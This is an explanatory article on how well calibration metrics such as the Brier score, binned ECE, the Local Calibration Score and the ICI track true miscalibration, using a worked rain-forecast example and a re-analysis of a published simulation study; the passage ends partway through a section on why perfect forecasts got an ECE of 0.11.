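# How well expected calibration error, the Brier score and similar metrics track true miscalibration

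## What miscalibration means and what the metrics compute

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely an event is, such as rain tomorrow, a default on a loan or a tumour in a scan. Calibration is the agreement between these numbers and how often the events happen. If it rains on about 70 of every 100 days given a 70% chance of rain, those forecasts are calibrated. If it rains on only 50 of them, they are miscalibrated. Meteorologists were the first to study calibration. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20 and 29%, or 23%, which is within the forecast range. It followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, or 53%, which is somewhat above the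 range.

Doctors, banks and machine-learning engineers usually judge how well a statistical model is calibrated with a metric, a single number computed from a list of forecasts and a list of outcomes. The two most widely used are the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950, and the expected calibration error (ECE), which became common in machine learning after 2015. Lane (2025) counted 82 metrics in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. Different metrics often rank the calibration of the same two models differently, and much of this disagreement arises because the metrics estimate different quantities, not because the data are noisy.

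### Score, outcome, true probability and calibration curve

In an invented town, the evening wind blows from the west half the time and from the east the other half. The chance of rain the next day is 3/4 after a west wind and 1/4 after an east wind, and nothing else anyone could observe changes these chances.

The score, $S$, is the probability of rain that a forecaster gives for a day. The outcome, $Y$, is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. The true probability, $Q$, is the actual chance of rain on that day, here 3/4 or 1/4. The calibration curve, $C$, is the share of days with a given score on which it rains, over an unlimited record of days. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if $C = S$ for every score they use.

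The pile may contain days of different kinds, so $C$ is an average of true probabilities and need not equal any of them. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) collects quotations in which researchers confuse this average with the individual probabilities. Its example is a calibrated model that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. Within that group, everyone in one subgroup could have cancer, compared with only 20% of another.

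Researchers with enough data can estimate the calibration curve from recorded scores and outcomes by pooling cases with similar scores. They cannot observe the true probability $Q$ for a single case, such as rain tomorrow, because the case happens only once and has a yes-or-no outcome. They know $Q$ only in simulations, where they choose it before drawing the outcomes.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) defines the true probability relative to the information available to the forecaster. If someone in the town bought a barometer, the westerly evenings might turn out to be a mixture of days with a 90% chance and days with a 60% chance, and 3/4 would be the average across them.

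### Two errors that share a name

"True miscalibration" can mean the distance from the score to the true probability. Its usual measure is the true squared error,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(S-Q)^2\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over an unlimited supply of cases. Papers abbreviate it as MSE. But the phrase can also mean the distance from the score to the calibration curve. This is the true calibration error, and it comes in an absolute version (L1), $\mathbb{E}|S-C|$, and a squared version (L2), $\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]$, of which some researchers take the square root.

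The term "true calibration error" can mislead readers because papers use it for different quantities. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, use it for the gap between score and calibration curve. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, use it for the gap between score and true probability.

A forecaster can have zero true calibration error and still have a positive true squared error. In the town, an informed forecaster checks the wind and gives the true chance of rain, either 3/4 or 1/4, while a constant forecaster says 0.5 every day. Both have a true calibration error of zero, the constant forecaster because it rains on half of all days. The informed forecaster's true squared error is 0, but the constant forecaster's is $0.25^2 = 0.0625$, because its forecast differs from the true chance by 0.25 every day.

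The missing piece has a name, grouping loss. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, describe it as the loss from giving the same score to cases whose true probabilities differ. Together with the calibration error it accounts for the whole true squared error, and the proof takes a few lines. Write the gap between score and truth as a detour through the calibration curve:

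$$S - Q = (S - C) + (C - Q).$$

Squaring gives $(S-C)^2$, $(C-Q)^2$ and a cross term $2(S-C)(C-Q)$. Now look at one pile of cases with the same score. Within the pile $S$ and $C$ are both fixed, so $S-C$ is a constant. And $C-Q$ averages to zero, since $C$ is the average of $Q$ over that very pile. The cross term therefore vanishes in every pile, which leaves

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-Q)^2]}_{\text{true squared error}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{squared calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}}.$$

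The grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities inside a pile, averaged over the piles. If the two cancer subgroups are the same size, each patient's score of 0.6 is wrong by 0.4, so the grouping loss in that pile is 0.16, even though the calibration error is zero. According to *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021), Murphy and Winkler observed in 1977 that forecasts can pass the group-wise test and still miss the true probabilities.

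The split also shows what recalibration can achieve. To recalibrate a model is to fit a function on held-out data that maps its scores to better probabilities. The best such function replaces each $S$ by its $C$, which removes the calibration error. It cannot reduce the grouping loss, because cases with the same old score all receive the same new one. Recalibration cannot improve the constant forecaster, whose forecasts would only get better with information about the wind.

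### What the Brier score adds up

The Brier score is the average squared gap between score and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(S_i - Y_i)^2 .$$

Brier's original version sums the squared gaps over both classes, rain and no rain, so its scores are exactly twice as large and range from 0 to 2. Both versions are still in use.

Nothing in the formula refers to the true probability, yet the score measures the distance to it. Take one case with true probability $q$ and score $s$. With probability $q$ the event happens and the penalty is $(1-s)^2$; otherwise the penalty is $s^2$. The expected penalty is

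$$q(1-s)^2 + (1-q)s^2 = s^2 - 2sq + q = (s-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Averaging over all cases gives the second identity:

$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(S-Q)^2] + \mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)].$$

The expected Brier score is the true squared error plus an irreducible term that comes from the randomness of the events themselves. This term does not contain $S$, so it is the same for all models that forecast the same cases. The difference between two such models' expected Brier scores therefore equals the difference between their true squared errors, and both measures rank the models in the same order. The Brier score has this property even though it needs only yes/no outcomes.

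The expected Brier score is better for the better model, but the outcomes in a finite test set are a random draw. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that a worse model can therefore score better by luck, though this happens less often as the sample grows.

Squared distance may also be the wrong measure. Hoessly repeats an example in which an event has a true probability of 10%, and one model predicts 0% while another predicts 25%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.1 and 0.1125, so the first model does better, since lower is better. If the event is a stroke, many people would prefer the 25% prediction. The logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, reverses the order because it is infinite when an event predicted at 0% occurs.

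Both the Brier score and the logarithmic loss are proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if the forecaster's expected score is best when they report the true probability, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The identity above proves that the Brier score is strictly proper, because $(s-q)^2$ reaches its minimum of zero only when $s = q$. If the town instead penalized the forecaster by the absolute gap $|S-Y|$, the rule would not be proper. On a westerly evening, reporting the true probability of 0.75 would give an average penalty of $0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.375$, while reporting 1 would give 0.25, so the forecaster would learn to exaggerate.

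Put the two identities together and the Brier score has three parts, a form that Charpentier and Fernandes Machado derive as a special case of a rule for all proper losses:

$$\text{expected Brier score} = \text{squared calibration error} + \text{grouping loss} + \text{irreducible term}.$$

For the town, the irreducible term is $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac34 = 0.1875$ every day. The table adds a third person, a forecaster who watches the wind but exaggerates, saying 0.8 and 0.2 when the true probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25.

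| Forecaster | Scores (west, east) | Squared calibration error | Grouping loss | Irreducible term | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.75, 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Exaggerating | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.19 |
| Constant | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |

The informed forecaster cannot improve but still has a Brier score of 0.1875. Someone who mistook that score for a calibration error would conclude that the forecasts are badly miscalibrated. Perez-Lebel and colleagues similarly note that a score of 0.15 may come from a model with optimal probabilities or from a poor model on nearly deterministic cases.

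Hoessly quantified this by simulation. When the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, perfect forecasts of 1,000 cases had a median Brier score of 0.167, and 95% of the runs fell between 0.154 and 0.179. Hoessly then took true probabilities from two models fitted to American health survey data, one for smoking and one for osteoporosis. Perfect smoking forecasts scored 0.168, but osteoporosis forecasts that were too high by 0.1 for practically everyone got a better (lower) score of 0.064. Only 7% of people in the data have osteoporosis, so most true probabilities are near zero and the irreducible term is small.

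The irreducible term is often much larger than the other terms in the Brier score. A forecast that misses the true probability by 0.1 raises the expected score by only 0.01, whatever the true probability is. Moving the true probability from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the expected score by 0.07, even if the forecast is perfect both times.

### A small decision tree, term by term

Shaker and Hüllermeier work through the three terms for a decision tree, a model that sorts cases into groups by simple questions and gives each group the share of positive training cases in it. Their tree asks one question and divides a row of cases into a left and a right half. From a handful of training examples it assigns a probability of 0.8 to every case on the left and 0.2 to every case on the right. The true averages of the two halves are 0.75 and 0.25 (the paper prints these two the wrong way round). Inside each half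 the true probabilities vary, up to 0.9 for the leftmost case. The expected loss splits as

$$0.38 = 0.005 + 0.025 + 0.35,$$

in the order calibration error, grouping loss, irreducible term. These are sums over both classes, so on the usual scale every number is half as large: $0.19 = 0.0025 + 0.0125 + 0.175$. The 0.0025 is just $(0.8-0.75)^2$.

Over nine tenths of the loss is irreducible. The rest is the true squared error, and calibration error makes up one sixth of it. A perfect calibration metric applied to this tree would measure only that sixth and leave out most of the error that a better model could remove.

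The example has two more versions, again in the paper's doubled units. A tree with no splits gives everyone a score of 0.5. Its calibration error is 0, its grouping loss rises to 0.15, and the total is 0.5. A tree that keeps splitting until every group is pure gives only scores of 0 and 1. Its grouping loss is 0.12, its calibration error rises to 0.29, and the total is about 0.75. Choosing among the three trees by calibration error alone would select the tree with no splits, which ignores its input.

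### Why a lower Brier score need not mean better calibration

A lower Brier score does not necessarily mean better calibration, though reference pages have long said it does. An older manual page for *sklearn.metrics.brier_score_loss*, in the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, says that the lower the Brier score, the better calibrated the predictions. LessWrong's *scoring rule* entry has almost the same sentence. Lane, in the review of 82 metrics, also writes that lower Brier scores mean a well-calibrated model, a few paragraphs after setting out a decomposition that shows why this does not follow.

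In the town example, a lower Brier score does not mean better calibration. The exaggerating forecaster scores 0.19 against the other's 0.25, but is the only one of the two who is miscalibrated. Watching the wind reduces the exaggerating forecaster's grouping loss by 0.0625, which is 25 times the calibration loss from exaggerating. Scikit-learn's developers now correctly explain in the *Probability calibration* guide that a lower Brier loss may come from a worse calibrated model that separates the cases much better, for instance because it uses many more features.

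Forecasts with equal Brier scores can also differ in calibration. In one of Hoessly's simulations, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, one set of forecasts was too high by 0.1 everywhere and another was off by 0.1 upwards or downwards at random. Both had a median Brier score of 0.176, against 0.166 for perfect forecasts, but the average forecast exceeded the observed frequency by 0.095 in the first set and matched it in the second. In the decomposition, the 0.01 that the uniform shift adds to the Brier score is all calibration error. With random shifts, cases scored 0.6 are an equal mix of true probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, which average 0.6, so away from the two ends of the scale the added 0.01 is all grouping loss.

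A lower expected Brier score does indicate better calibration when two models group the cases identically and differ only in the probabilities they assign. Their grouping losses are then equal, so any difference in expected Brier score is a difference in squared calibration error. In Kull and Flach's worked example, two models both give 0.9 to the first four of eight cases. For the remaining four, one gives 0.3 and the other gives 0.4. Their Brier scores on the usual scale are 0.25 and 0.235. Both have a grouping loss of 0.031 and an irreducible loss of 0.1875, so the gap of 0.015 comes entirely from calibration. The common practical case is comparing a model with a recalibrated copy of itself, provided that the recalibration does not merge distinct scores.

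### Binned expected calibration error

The ECE aims at the calibration error alone. Its difficulty is the pile. Models rarely give exactly the same score twice, so there is usually one case per pile and no frequency to compute. The remedy is to cut the scale from 0 to 1 into bins and pool the cases whose scores fall into the same one. With $n_b$ cases in bin $b$, mean score $\bar s_b$ and observed frequency $\bar y_b$,

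$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar s_b - \bar y_b\big| .$$

Suppose a forecaster's record covers 100 days in three bins of equal width.

| Bin | Days | Mean score | Days with rain | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 40 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 20 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 40 | 0.80 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The ECE is $0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.10$. This value depends on choices that the name "ECE" doesn't specify. Squaring the gaps in the table instead of taking their absolute values gives 0.012, or 0.11 after a square root. Roelofs and colleagues use this version in their experiments because it gives more weight to very poor forecasts.

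The ECE also depends on the number of bins. Pooling the two lower bins gives one bin of 60 days, with a mean score of 0.30 and a rain frequency of 0.30. The forecaster was too high on some of these days and too low on others, so the errors cancel and the ECE falls to 0.06, although no forecast has changed.

With unlimited data, pooling scores into bins can lower the apparent calibration error but cannot raise it, because the absolute value of an average gap is never larger than the average of the absolute gaps. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) contains the short proof. For squared gaps, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) likewise treats the binned error as a weaker notion of calibration than the unbinned one. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that binning turns calibration error inside a bin into grouping loss, because cases with different scores now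 count as one group. Very narrow bins don't solve the problem in practice, since a bin with few cases has a gap from chance alone, which raises the ECE. This is also why some researchers replace bins with smooth curves.

Bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of cases. Roelofs and colleagues described 15 equal-width bins as the most popular choice at the time. The two methods can give quite different ECEs when a model's scores cluster. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), language models answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, mostly using a few values. The ECEs from equal-width and equal-count bins differed by as much as 0.037 on the same answers and confidence reports. On a scale from 0 to 20, the difference was typically below 0.01.

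The "expected" in "expected calibration error" is unfortunate, because the formula computes a weighted average over a finite sample. Roelofs and colleagues, and later Silva Filho and colleagues, therefore prefer to read the E in ECE as "estimated".

With unlimited data and bins narrow enough to separate their scores, the town's informed and constant forecasters would each have an ECE of 0, and the exaggerating forecaster would have an ECE of 0.05. The Brier score instead ranks the constant forecaster last. Both rankings are correct for what each metric measures. The ECE has no term for grouping loss, so a forecaster who always announces the event's overall frequency gets an ECE of zero.

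When there are more than two possible answers, evaluators also have to choose which probability to check. Many machine-learning papers check only the probability of the model's top-ranked answer, a practice that Silva Filho and colleagues call confidence calibration. They calculate the ECE for one model on a toy set of 30 cases with three classes, and get 0.187 for the probabilities of the first class and 0.212 for those of the top answers.

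## Known probabilities distorted on purpose: which metrics kept the order

In a simulation, researchers choose the true probabilities, so they can also choose how wrong the forecasts are. Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues (2024) did this in *From Uncertainty to Precision* to compare calibration metrics. They generated events with known probabilities, distorted those probabilities by a fixed rule, and treated the results as the scores of a badly calibrated model. A good metric should rise and fall with the true squared error.

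### The two distortions

Each simulated case has four features, $x_1$ to $x_4$, with random values between 0 and 1, and a noise term $\varepsilon$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Together they give the log-odds $\eta$, the logarithm of the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. The logistic function turns the log-odds into the true probability $p$:

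$$\eta = -0.1x_1 + 0.05x_2 + 0.2x_3 - 0.05x_4 + \varepsilon, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}.$$

The outcome is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The features account for less than 2% of the variance of $\eta$, and the noise accounts for the rest. The true probabilities average 0.51, and almost all lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

One distortion raises the true probability $p$ to the power $\alpha$, giving the score $p^{\alpha}$. The other multiplies the log-odds $\eta$ by $\gamma$, giving the score $1/(1+e^{-\gamma\eta})$. The paper shows results for $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ at 1/3, 1 and 3, with the other parameter kept at 1. When both are 1, the scores equal the true probabilities.

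| True probability | $\alpha=1/3$ | $\alpha=3$ | $\gamma=1/3$ | $\gamma=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The power $\alpha$ raises all scores at 1/3 and lowers them at 3, so they consistently overstate or understate the true probabilities. The factor $\gamma$ leaves 0.5 unchanged. At 1/3 it pulls the other scores towards 0.5 (underconfidence), and at 3 it pushes them towards 0 and 1 (overconfidence).

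The paper's printed formula for the second distortion mistakenly multiplies only the $x_1$ term by $\gamma$. The code in *Calibration*, a chapter of the paper's online notebook, multiplies the whole of $\eta$. With $\gamma=3$, the printed formula would produce a true squared error of only about 0.0007. The plots must have been made with the code's version, because according to the notebook, $\gamma=3$ puts an average of 43 of the 800 test cases below 0.05 or above 0.95, and the printed formula could hardly ever produce such scores. The signs of two coefficients also differ between the paper's formulas, and the equation above follows the code.

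For each value of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, the team simulated 200 samples of 2,000 cases. The code sets aside 60% of each sample to fit recalibration functions and calculates the metrics on the remaining 800 cases.

### Why accuracy and AUC can stay the same

Many evaluations of classifiers report accuracy or AUC instead of a calibration metric. Accuracy is the share of cases that fall on the correct side of a threshold, usually 0.5. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random case where the event happened scores higher than a random case where it did not.

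AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Both distortions are strictly increasing functions of $p$, so they keep the order and leave AUC unchanged, however far the scores move from the true probabilities.

Accuracy at 0.5 does not change under the $\gamma$ distortion either, because multiplying the log-odds by a positive number never moves a score across 0.5. It does change under the $\alpha$ distortion, although the paper reports that it doesn't. With $\alpha=1/3$, any case with a true probability above 1/8 gets a score above 0.5. That covers practically all cases, so accuracy equals the event rate of about 51%, compared with about 60% for the true probabilities. With $\alpha=3$, only about one case in 200 still has a score above 0.5, and accuracy is about 49%. The published plots show no such drop because the notebook's code calculates accuracy from the true probabilities instead of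 the distorted scores. A table in the same notebook does show the effect for $\alpha=1/3$, where the share of correct predictions equals the share of events in each of ten groups of cases.

So overconfidence and underconfidence around 0.5 leave both measures unchanged, while a shift of all scores in one direction changes accuracy but not AUC.

### How wrong the distorted scores are

The paper displays the true squared errors only as box plots, but numerical integration over the distribution of $\eta$ gives their expected values.

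| Scores | True squared error | Average absolute error (L1) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0.236 |
| $\gamma=1/3$ | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0.242 |
| $\gamma=3$ | 0.024 | 0.139 | 0.260 |
| $\alpha=1/3$ | 0.083 | 0.283 | 0.319 |
| $\alpha=3$ | 0.128 | 0.356 | 0.364 |

The worst distortion has about 21 times the true squared error of the mildest, and tripling the log-odds produces four times as much error as dividing them by three.

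Each distortion maps different true probabilities to different scores, so all cases with the same score have the same true probability. The design therefore has no grouping loss, and the calibration curve gives the true probability at each score. All of the true squared error is calibration error, which perfect recalibration would remove. The team fitted six recalibration functions to the scores with $\gamma=3$, and each reduced the true squared error on the test cases.

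Fernandes Machado and colleagues found that the Brier score followed the true squared error but exceeded 0.23 even when the scores were the true probabilities. The Local Calibration Score (LCS), which they introduced in the same paper, was close to 0 in that case. They judged the ECE less suitable, though their version compared scores with the share of correct predictions instead of the share of events.

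The 0.23 is the irreducible term. The average of $p(1-p)$ equals $m(1-m)$, where $m$ is the average true probability, minus the variance of the true probabilities. Here that is

$$0.512 \times 0.488 - 0.014 = 0.236.$$

The events in this simulation are nearly as unpredictable as tosses of a fair coin, which has the largest possible irreducible term, 0.25. The irreducible term is 0.236 in every row of the table, so the expected Brier score puts the five sets of scores in the right order. The paper lists this high value as a limitation of the Brier score, but it only matters when someone judges a single model on its own.

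Sometimes an evaluator can estimate the irreducible term and remove it. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating probability forecasts*, consider groups of events with a common true probability, such as borrowers whom a bank has put in the same risk class. If a share $\bar y$ of the $k$ borrowers in a group defaults, then $\tfrac{k}{k-1}\,\bar y(1-\bar y)$ is an unbiased estimate of $p(1-p)$ for that group. Subtracting the average of these estimates from the Brier score gives an estimate of the true squared error. The method assumes that borrowers in the same class have the same risk.

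### The Local Calibration Score and the Integrated Calibration Index

The LCS estimates the calibration curve with a moving average instead of bins. The notebook's code calculates it in four steps:

1. Place 100 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, and keep those within the range of the observed scores.
2. At each point, take the 15% of cases with the nearest scores and average their outcomes. With 800 test cases, this is an average of 120 outcomes.
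3. Square the gap between this average and the point.
4. Average the squared gaps, giving more weight to points where scores are common.

As a formula, with points $l_i$, local averages $\hat g(l_i)$ and weights $w_i$ that sum to 1,

$$\text{LCS} = \sum_i w_i\,\big(\hat g(l_i) - l_i\big)^2 .$$

With $\alpha=1/3$, for example, cases that score around 0.80 have a true probability of about 0.51, so the local average there is also close to 0.51 and the squared gap is about 0.08.

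The LCS of perfect forecasts is small but not zero, because an average of 120 outcomes differs from its expected value by chance. The expected squared difference is about $0.236/120 = 0.002$, a third of the true squared error at $\gamma=1/3$. The weights are also less precise than the definition suggests. To avoid errors near 0 and 1, the code adds mirror images of the scores beyond both ends of the scale before it estimates how common each score is. The statistical software chooses its smoothing width from this enlarged data. The width is about 0.16, more than the standard deviation of the true probabilities (0.12), so rare scores get more weight than their share of the cases.

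Medical statisticians had already developed a metric similar to the LCS, which Austin and Steyerberg (2019) describe in *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics*. The ICI also uses a smooth curve through the outcomes, fitted with a local regression method called loess. It is the mean absolute gap between score and curve, $|S-\hat g(S)|$, over all cases. The ICI therefore estimates the L1 calibration error, while the LCS estimates the squared error. With a perfectly estimated curve, the ICI would reproduce the table's column of absolute errors and the LCS its column of true squared errors.

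The estimated calibration index (ECI), like the LCS, uses squared gaps to a smooth curve, but it runs from 0 to 100. *Sample size calculation to externally validate scoring systems* notes that a low ECI does not guarantee good calibration and mentions a poorly calibrated model with an ECI of 1.67. That value looks small because the gaps are squared. If the ECI is the mean squared gap times 100, as its range suggests, 1.67 corresponds to a typical gap of 13 percentage points.

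Austin and Steyerberg tested the ICI on simulated data too. They generated outcomes from a logistic model in which one feature had a curved effect, then fitted one model with the curve and one without it. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting, with samples of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 cases. The correct model's ICI fell towards zero as the samples grew, and the wrong model's ICI rose with the strength of the omitted curve. In a companion simulation, the wrong model left out an interaction between two features. This omission causes grouping loss, which the ICI does not measure.

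The LCS has the same gap, but the experiment with $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ could not show it because the design has no grouping loss. A forecaster who gave every case there a score of 0.512 would have no calibration error, like the constant forecaster in the town. But the true squared error would be 0.014, more than twice the error at $\gamma=1/3$. A perfect version of the LCS would rank this forecaster ahead of the scores with $\gamma=1/3$. The expected Brier scores give the correct order, with 0.250 for this forecaster and 0.242 for $\gamma=1/3$. Such a forecaster is realistic, since a logistic regression on the four features would give everyone a score near 0.5.

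### When absolute and squared errors disagree

An ECE that compares scores with event frequencies would also have ranked the distortions correctly, given unlimited data. The true L1 errors in the table, from 0.064 to 0.356, are in the same order as the true squared errors, and binning hardly changes them. Under $\alpha$, all gaps between score and true probability have the same sign, so nothing cancels inside a bin and the binned ECE equals the L1 error. Under $\gamma$, the sign changes only at 0.5, so with ten equal-count bins, errors cancel only in the bin that contains 0.5. The errors there are tiny, so the cancellation lowers the ECE at $\gamma=3$ by about 0.001.

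For $\alpha=1/3$ and 2,000 sampled cases, the notebook lists the mean score and the event frequency in each of ten bins. The mean score is higher in every bin, so the ECE is the overall average score (0.794) minus the overall event frequency (0.510), which is 0.284. With unlimited data it would be 0.283.

But the L1 and squared errors agree because of these particular distortions. They would rank two models differently if model A were off by 0.1 on every case, and model B were off by 0.4 on a tenth of the cases and exactly right on the others.

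| Model | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A: off by 0.1 everywhere | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| B: off by 0.4 on a tenth of cases | 0.04 | 0.016 |

The ICI and the ECE, which use absolute gaps, would rank B as better calibrated, while the LCS and the Brier score would rank A as better. More data would not resolve the disagreement, because each metric would be correctly estimating its own quantity.

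A short identity shows when such reversals can happen:

$$\text{average squared gap} = (\text{average absolute gap})^2 + \text{variance of the absolute gaps}.$$

For A this is $0.01 + 0$, and for B it is $0.0016 + 0.0144$. Squared error also penalizes uneven errors, so the order can flip when the model with the smaller average gap concentrates its errors in a few cases. In the $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ experiment, the variance adds at most 0.005 to any row, too little to change the order.

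Austin and Steyerberg compared four models that predicted death within 30 days for 6,932 patients hospitalized with a heart attack. By the ICI, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) was the worst, at 0.027, and a flexible logistic regression was the best, at 0.013. By Emax, the largest gap anywhere on the curve, the random forest was the best, at 0.066, compared with 0.227 for the flexible logistic regression. Emax is unstable because the largest gap can occur where there are very few patients. When the researchers swapped one smoothing routine for a similar one, the Emax of a simpler logistic regression fell from 0.238 to 0.158, while its ICI moved only from 0.014 to 0.013. The bootstrap intervals for the differences in Emax all included zero, so the ICI ranking of the random forest has stronger support.

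Calibration metrics often rank the same methods differently. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) used 32 variants of the calibration error to rank eight recalibration techniques for an image classifier, and the rankings differed greatly even though every variant scored the same predictions.

*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) calls the L1 error the most interpretable, because it is the average gap in probability. The L1 error also limits how much, on average, a decision-maker's expected results can differ if they rely on the scores instead of the calibration curve. The advantage of the squared error is that it equals the amount by which perfect recalibration would lower the expected Brier score, so an evaluator can estimate it by fitting a recalibration function and measuring how much the score improves on held-out cases.

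This method does not carry over directly to absolute gaps. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove that no single proper scoring rule yields the L1 error in this way. Lai and colleagues similarly note that the Brier score's shortcut for comparing squared distances to the true probability has no counterpart for absolute distances.

Berta and colleagues get around the problem by letting the scoring rule depend on the score itself. For yes/no events, they fit a recalibration function on some of the data, then use it on each remaining case only to judge whether the event frequency is above or below the model's score. They count $Y-S$ if it is above and $S-Y$ if it is below, and the average of these numbers is the estimate. If the direction is right for every score, the expected value of the estimate is exactly the L1 error, and a wrong direction can only lower it. With $\alpha=1/3$,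 the event frequency is judged to be below the score in every case, so the estimate is the average score minus the event rate, about 0.283.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* points out that estimating either error from a finite sample requires some assumption about the calibration curve. For the LCS and the ICI, the assumption is that cases with similar scores have similar event frequencies, which holds in the simulation because the curve is smooth by construction.

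### How small a distortion the Brier score can detect

The Brier score ranks the distortions correctly on average, but a test set is a single random draw. Suppose that a case has a true probability $p$ and a distorted score $p+d$. The distorted score's penalty exceeds that of the true probability by

$$(p+d-Y)^2 - (p-Y)^2 = d^2 + 2d\,(p-Y).$$

Since $Y$ equals $p$ on average, the last term averages to zero, and the expected difference is $d^2$. But in a single case the last term varies with a standard deviation of $2|d|\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is usually much larger than $d^2$. Over $n$ independent cases with distortions of the same size,

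$$\text{expected difference} = d^2, \qquad \text{noise} \approx 2\,|d|\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Lai and colleagues prove a general version for any two forecasters, in which the noise depends on how much the two forecasts differ, not on how wrong each one is.

For probabilities near 0.5, the expected difference in Brier score divided by the noise is $|d|\sqrt n$. For the difference to be twice the noise, an evaluator needs about 400 cases for a distortion of 0.1, about 1,600 for 0.05 and about 40,000 for 0.01. With 800 cases and a distortion of 0.01, the true probabilities would get the better Brier score in only about 61% of test sets. Rarer events need fewer cases for the same distortion, because $p(1-p)$ is smaller. If the true probability is 0.05, about 7,600 cases are enough for a distortion of 0.01, though that distortion is also a larger share of the risk than it would be near 0.5.

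The mildest distortion in the experiment, $\gamma=1/3$, is just large enough for 800 cases. The expected difference in Brier score is 0.0060. The distortions vary in size from case to case, so the noise formula needs the average of $d^2p(1-p)$, which is 0.00129. The noise is then

$$2\sqrt{0.00129/800} = 0.0025.$$

The expected difference is 2.4 times the noise, so the true probabilities beat the distorted scores in about 99% of test sets. For $\gamma=3$, $\alpha=1/3$ and $\alpha=3$, it is 4.7, 8.4 and 10.4 times the noise, so the wrong order is practically impossible.

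These figures apply when both sets of scores refer to the same cases and outcomes. If an evaluator tested the true probabilities on one sample of 800 and the distorted scores on another, the noise would rise to about 0.0042 and the distorted scores would beat the true probabilities about 8% of the time. The notebook's code uses the same cases, because it reuses the same 200 random seeds for every value of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. But the published box plots show the 200 Brier scores for each value side by side without showing which scores share a seed, which makes the Brier score look less sensitive than it is.

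Pairing helps more when the forecasts are more similar. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) compares forecasts of video game matches. For two forecasters with a correlation of 0.969, the paired standard error of the Brier difference was about a quarter of the standard error of a single Brier score. At a correlation of 0.63, the two standard errors were about equal.

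Outside simulations nobody knows $p(1-p)$ for each case, but it can never exceed 1/4, and this bound gives a cautious margin of error. Lai and colleagues applied it to rain forecasts that the US National Weather Service issued for Queens, New York, between June 2007 and March 2009. Forecasts made one day ahead had a Brier score of 0.125. Forecasts made two days ahead were worse by 0.021, with a 95% margin of error of ±0.010, so they were clearly less accurate. Forecasts made seven days ahead were worse than those made six days ahead by only 0.007, with the same margin, and 22 months of daily forecasts were too few to show that this difference was real.

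## Why perfect forecasts received an ECE of 0.11 in that experiment

Fernandes Machado and colleagues judged the ECE less suitable than the other metrics partly because it gave a poor value to perfect forecasts. In their notebook, the ECE of the true probabilities on a sample of 2,000 cases is 0.110. No forecast can be better than the true probability, so the value should be near zero. Random noise in the simulation, the explanation given in the notebook chapter *Calibration*, accounts for only about a quarter of the difference. The rest comes from the formula, which compares each score with the wrong frequency.

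### A gap of 1 − 2p below one half

The notebook's code sorts the cases by score into ten bins of equal size and compares the mean score in each bin with the share of correct predictions. A score above 0.5 counts as a prediction that the event will happen, and any other score as a prediction that it won't.

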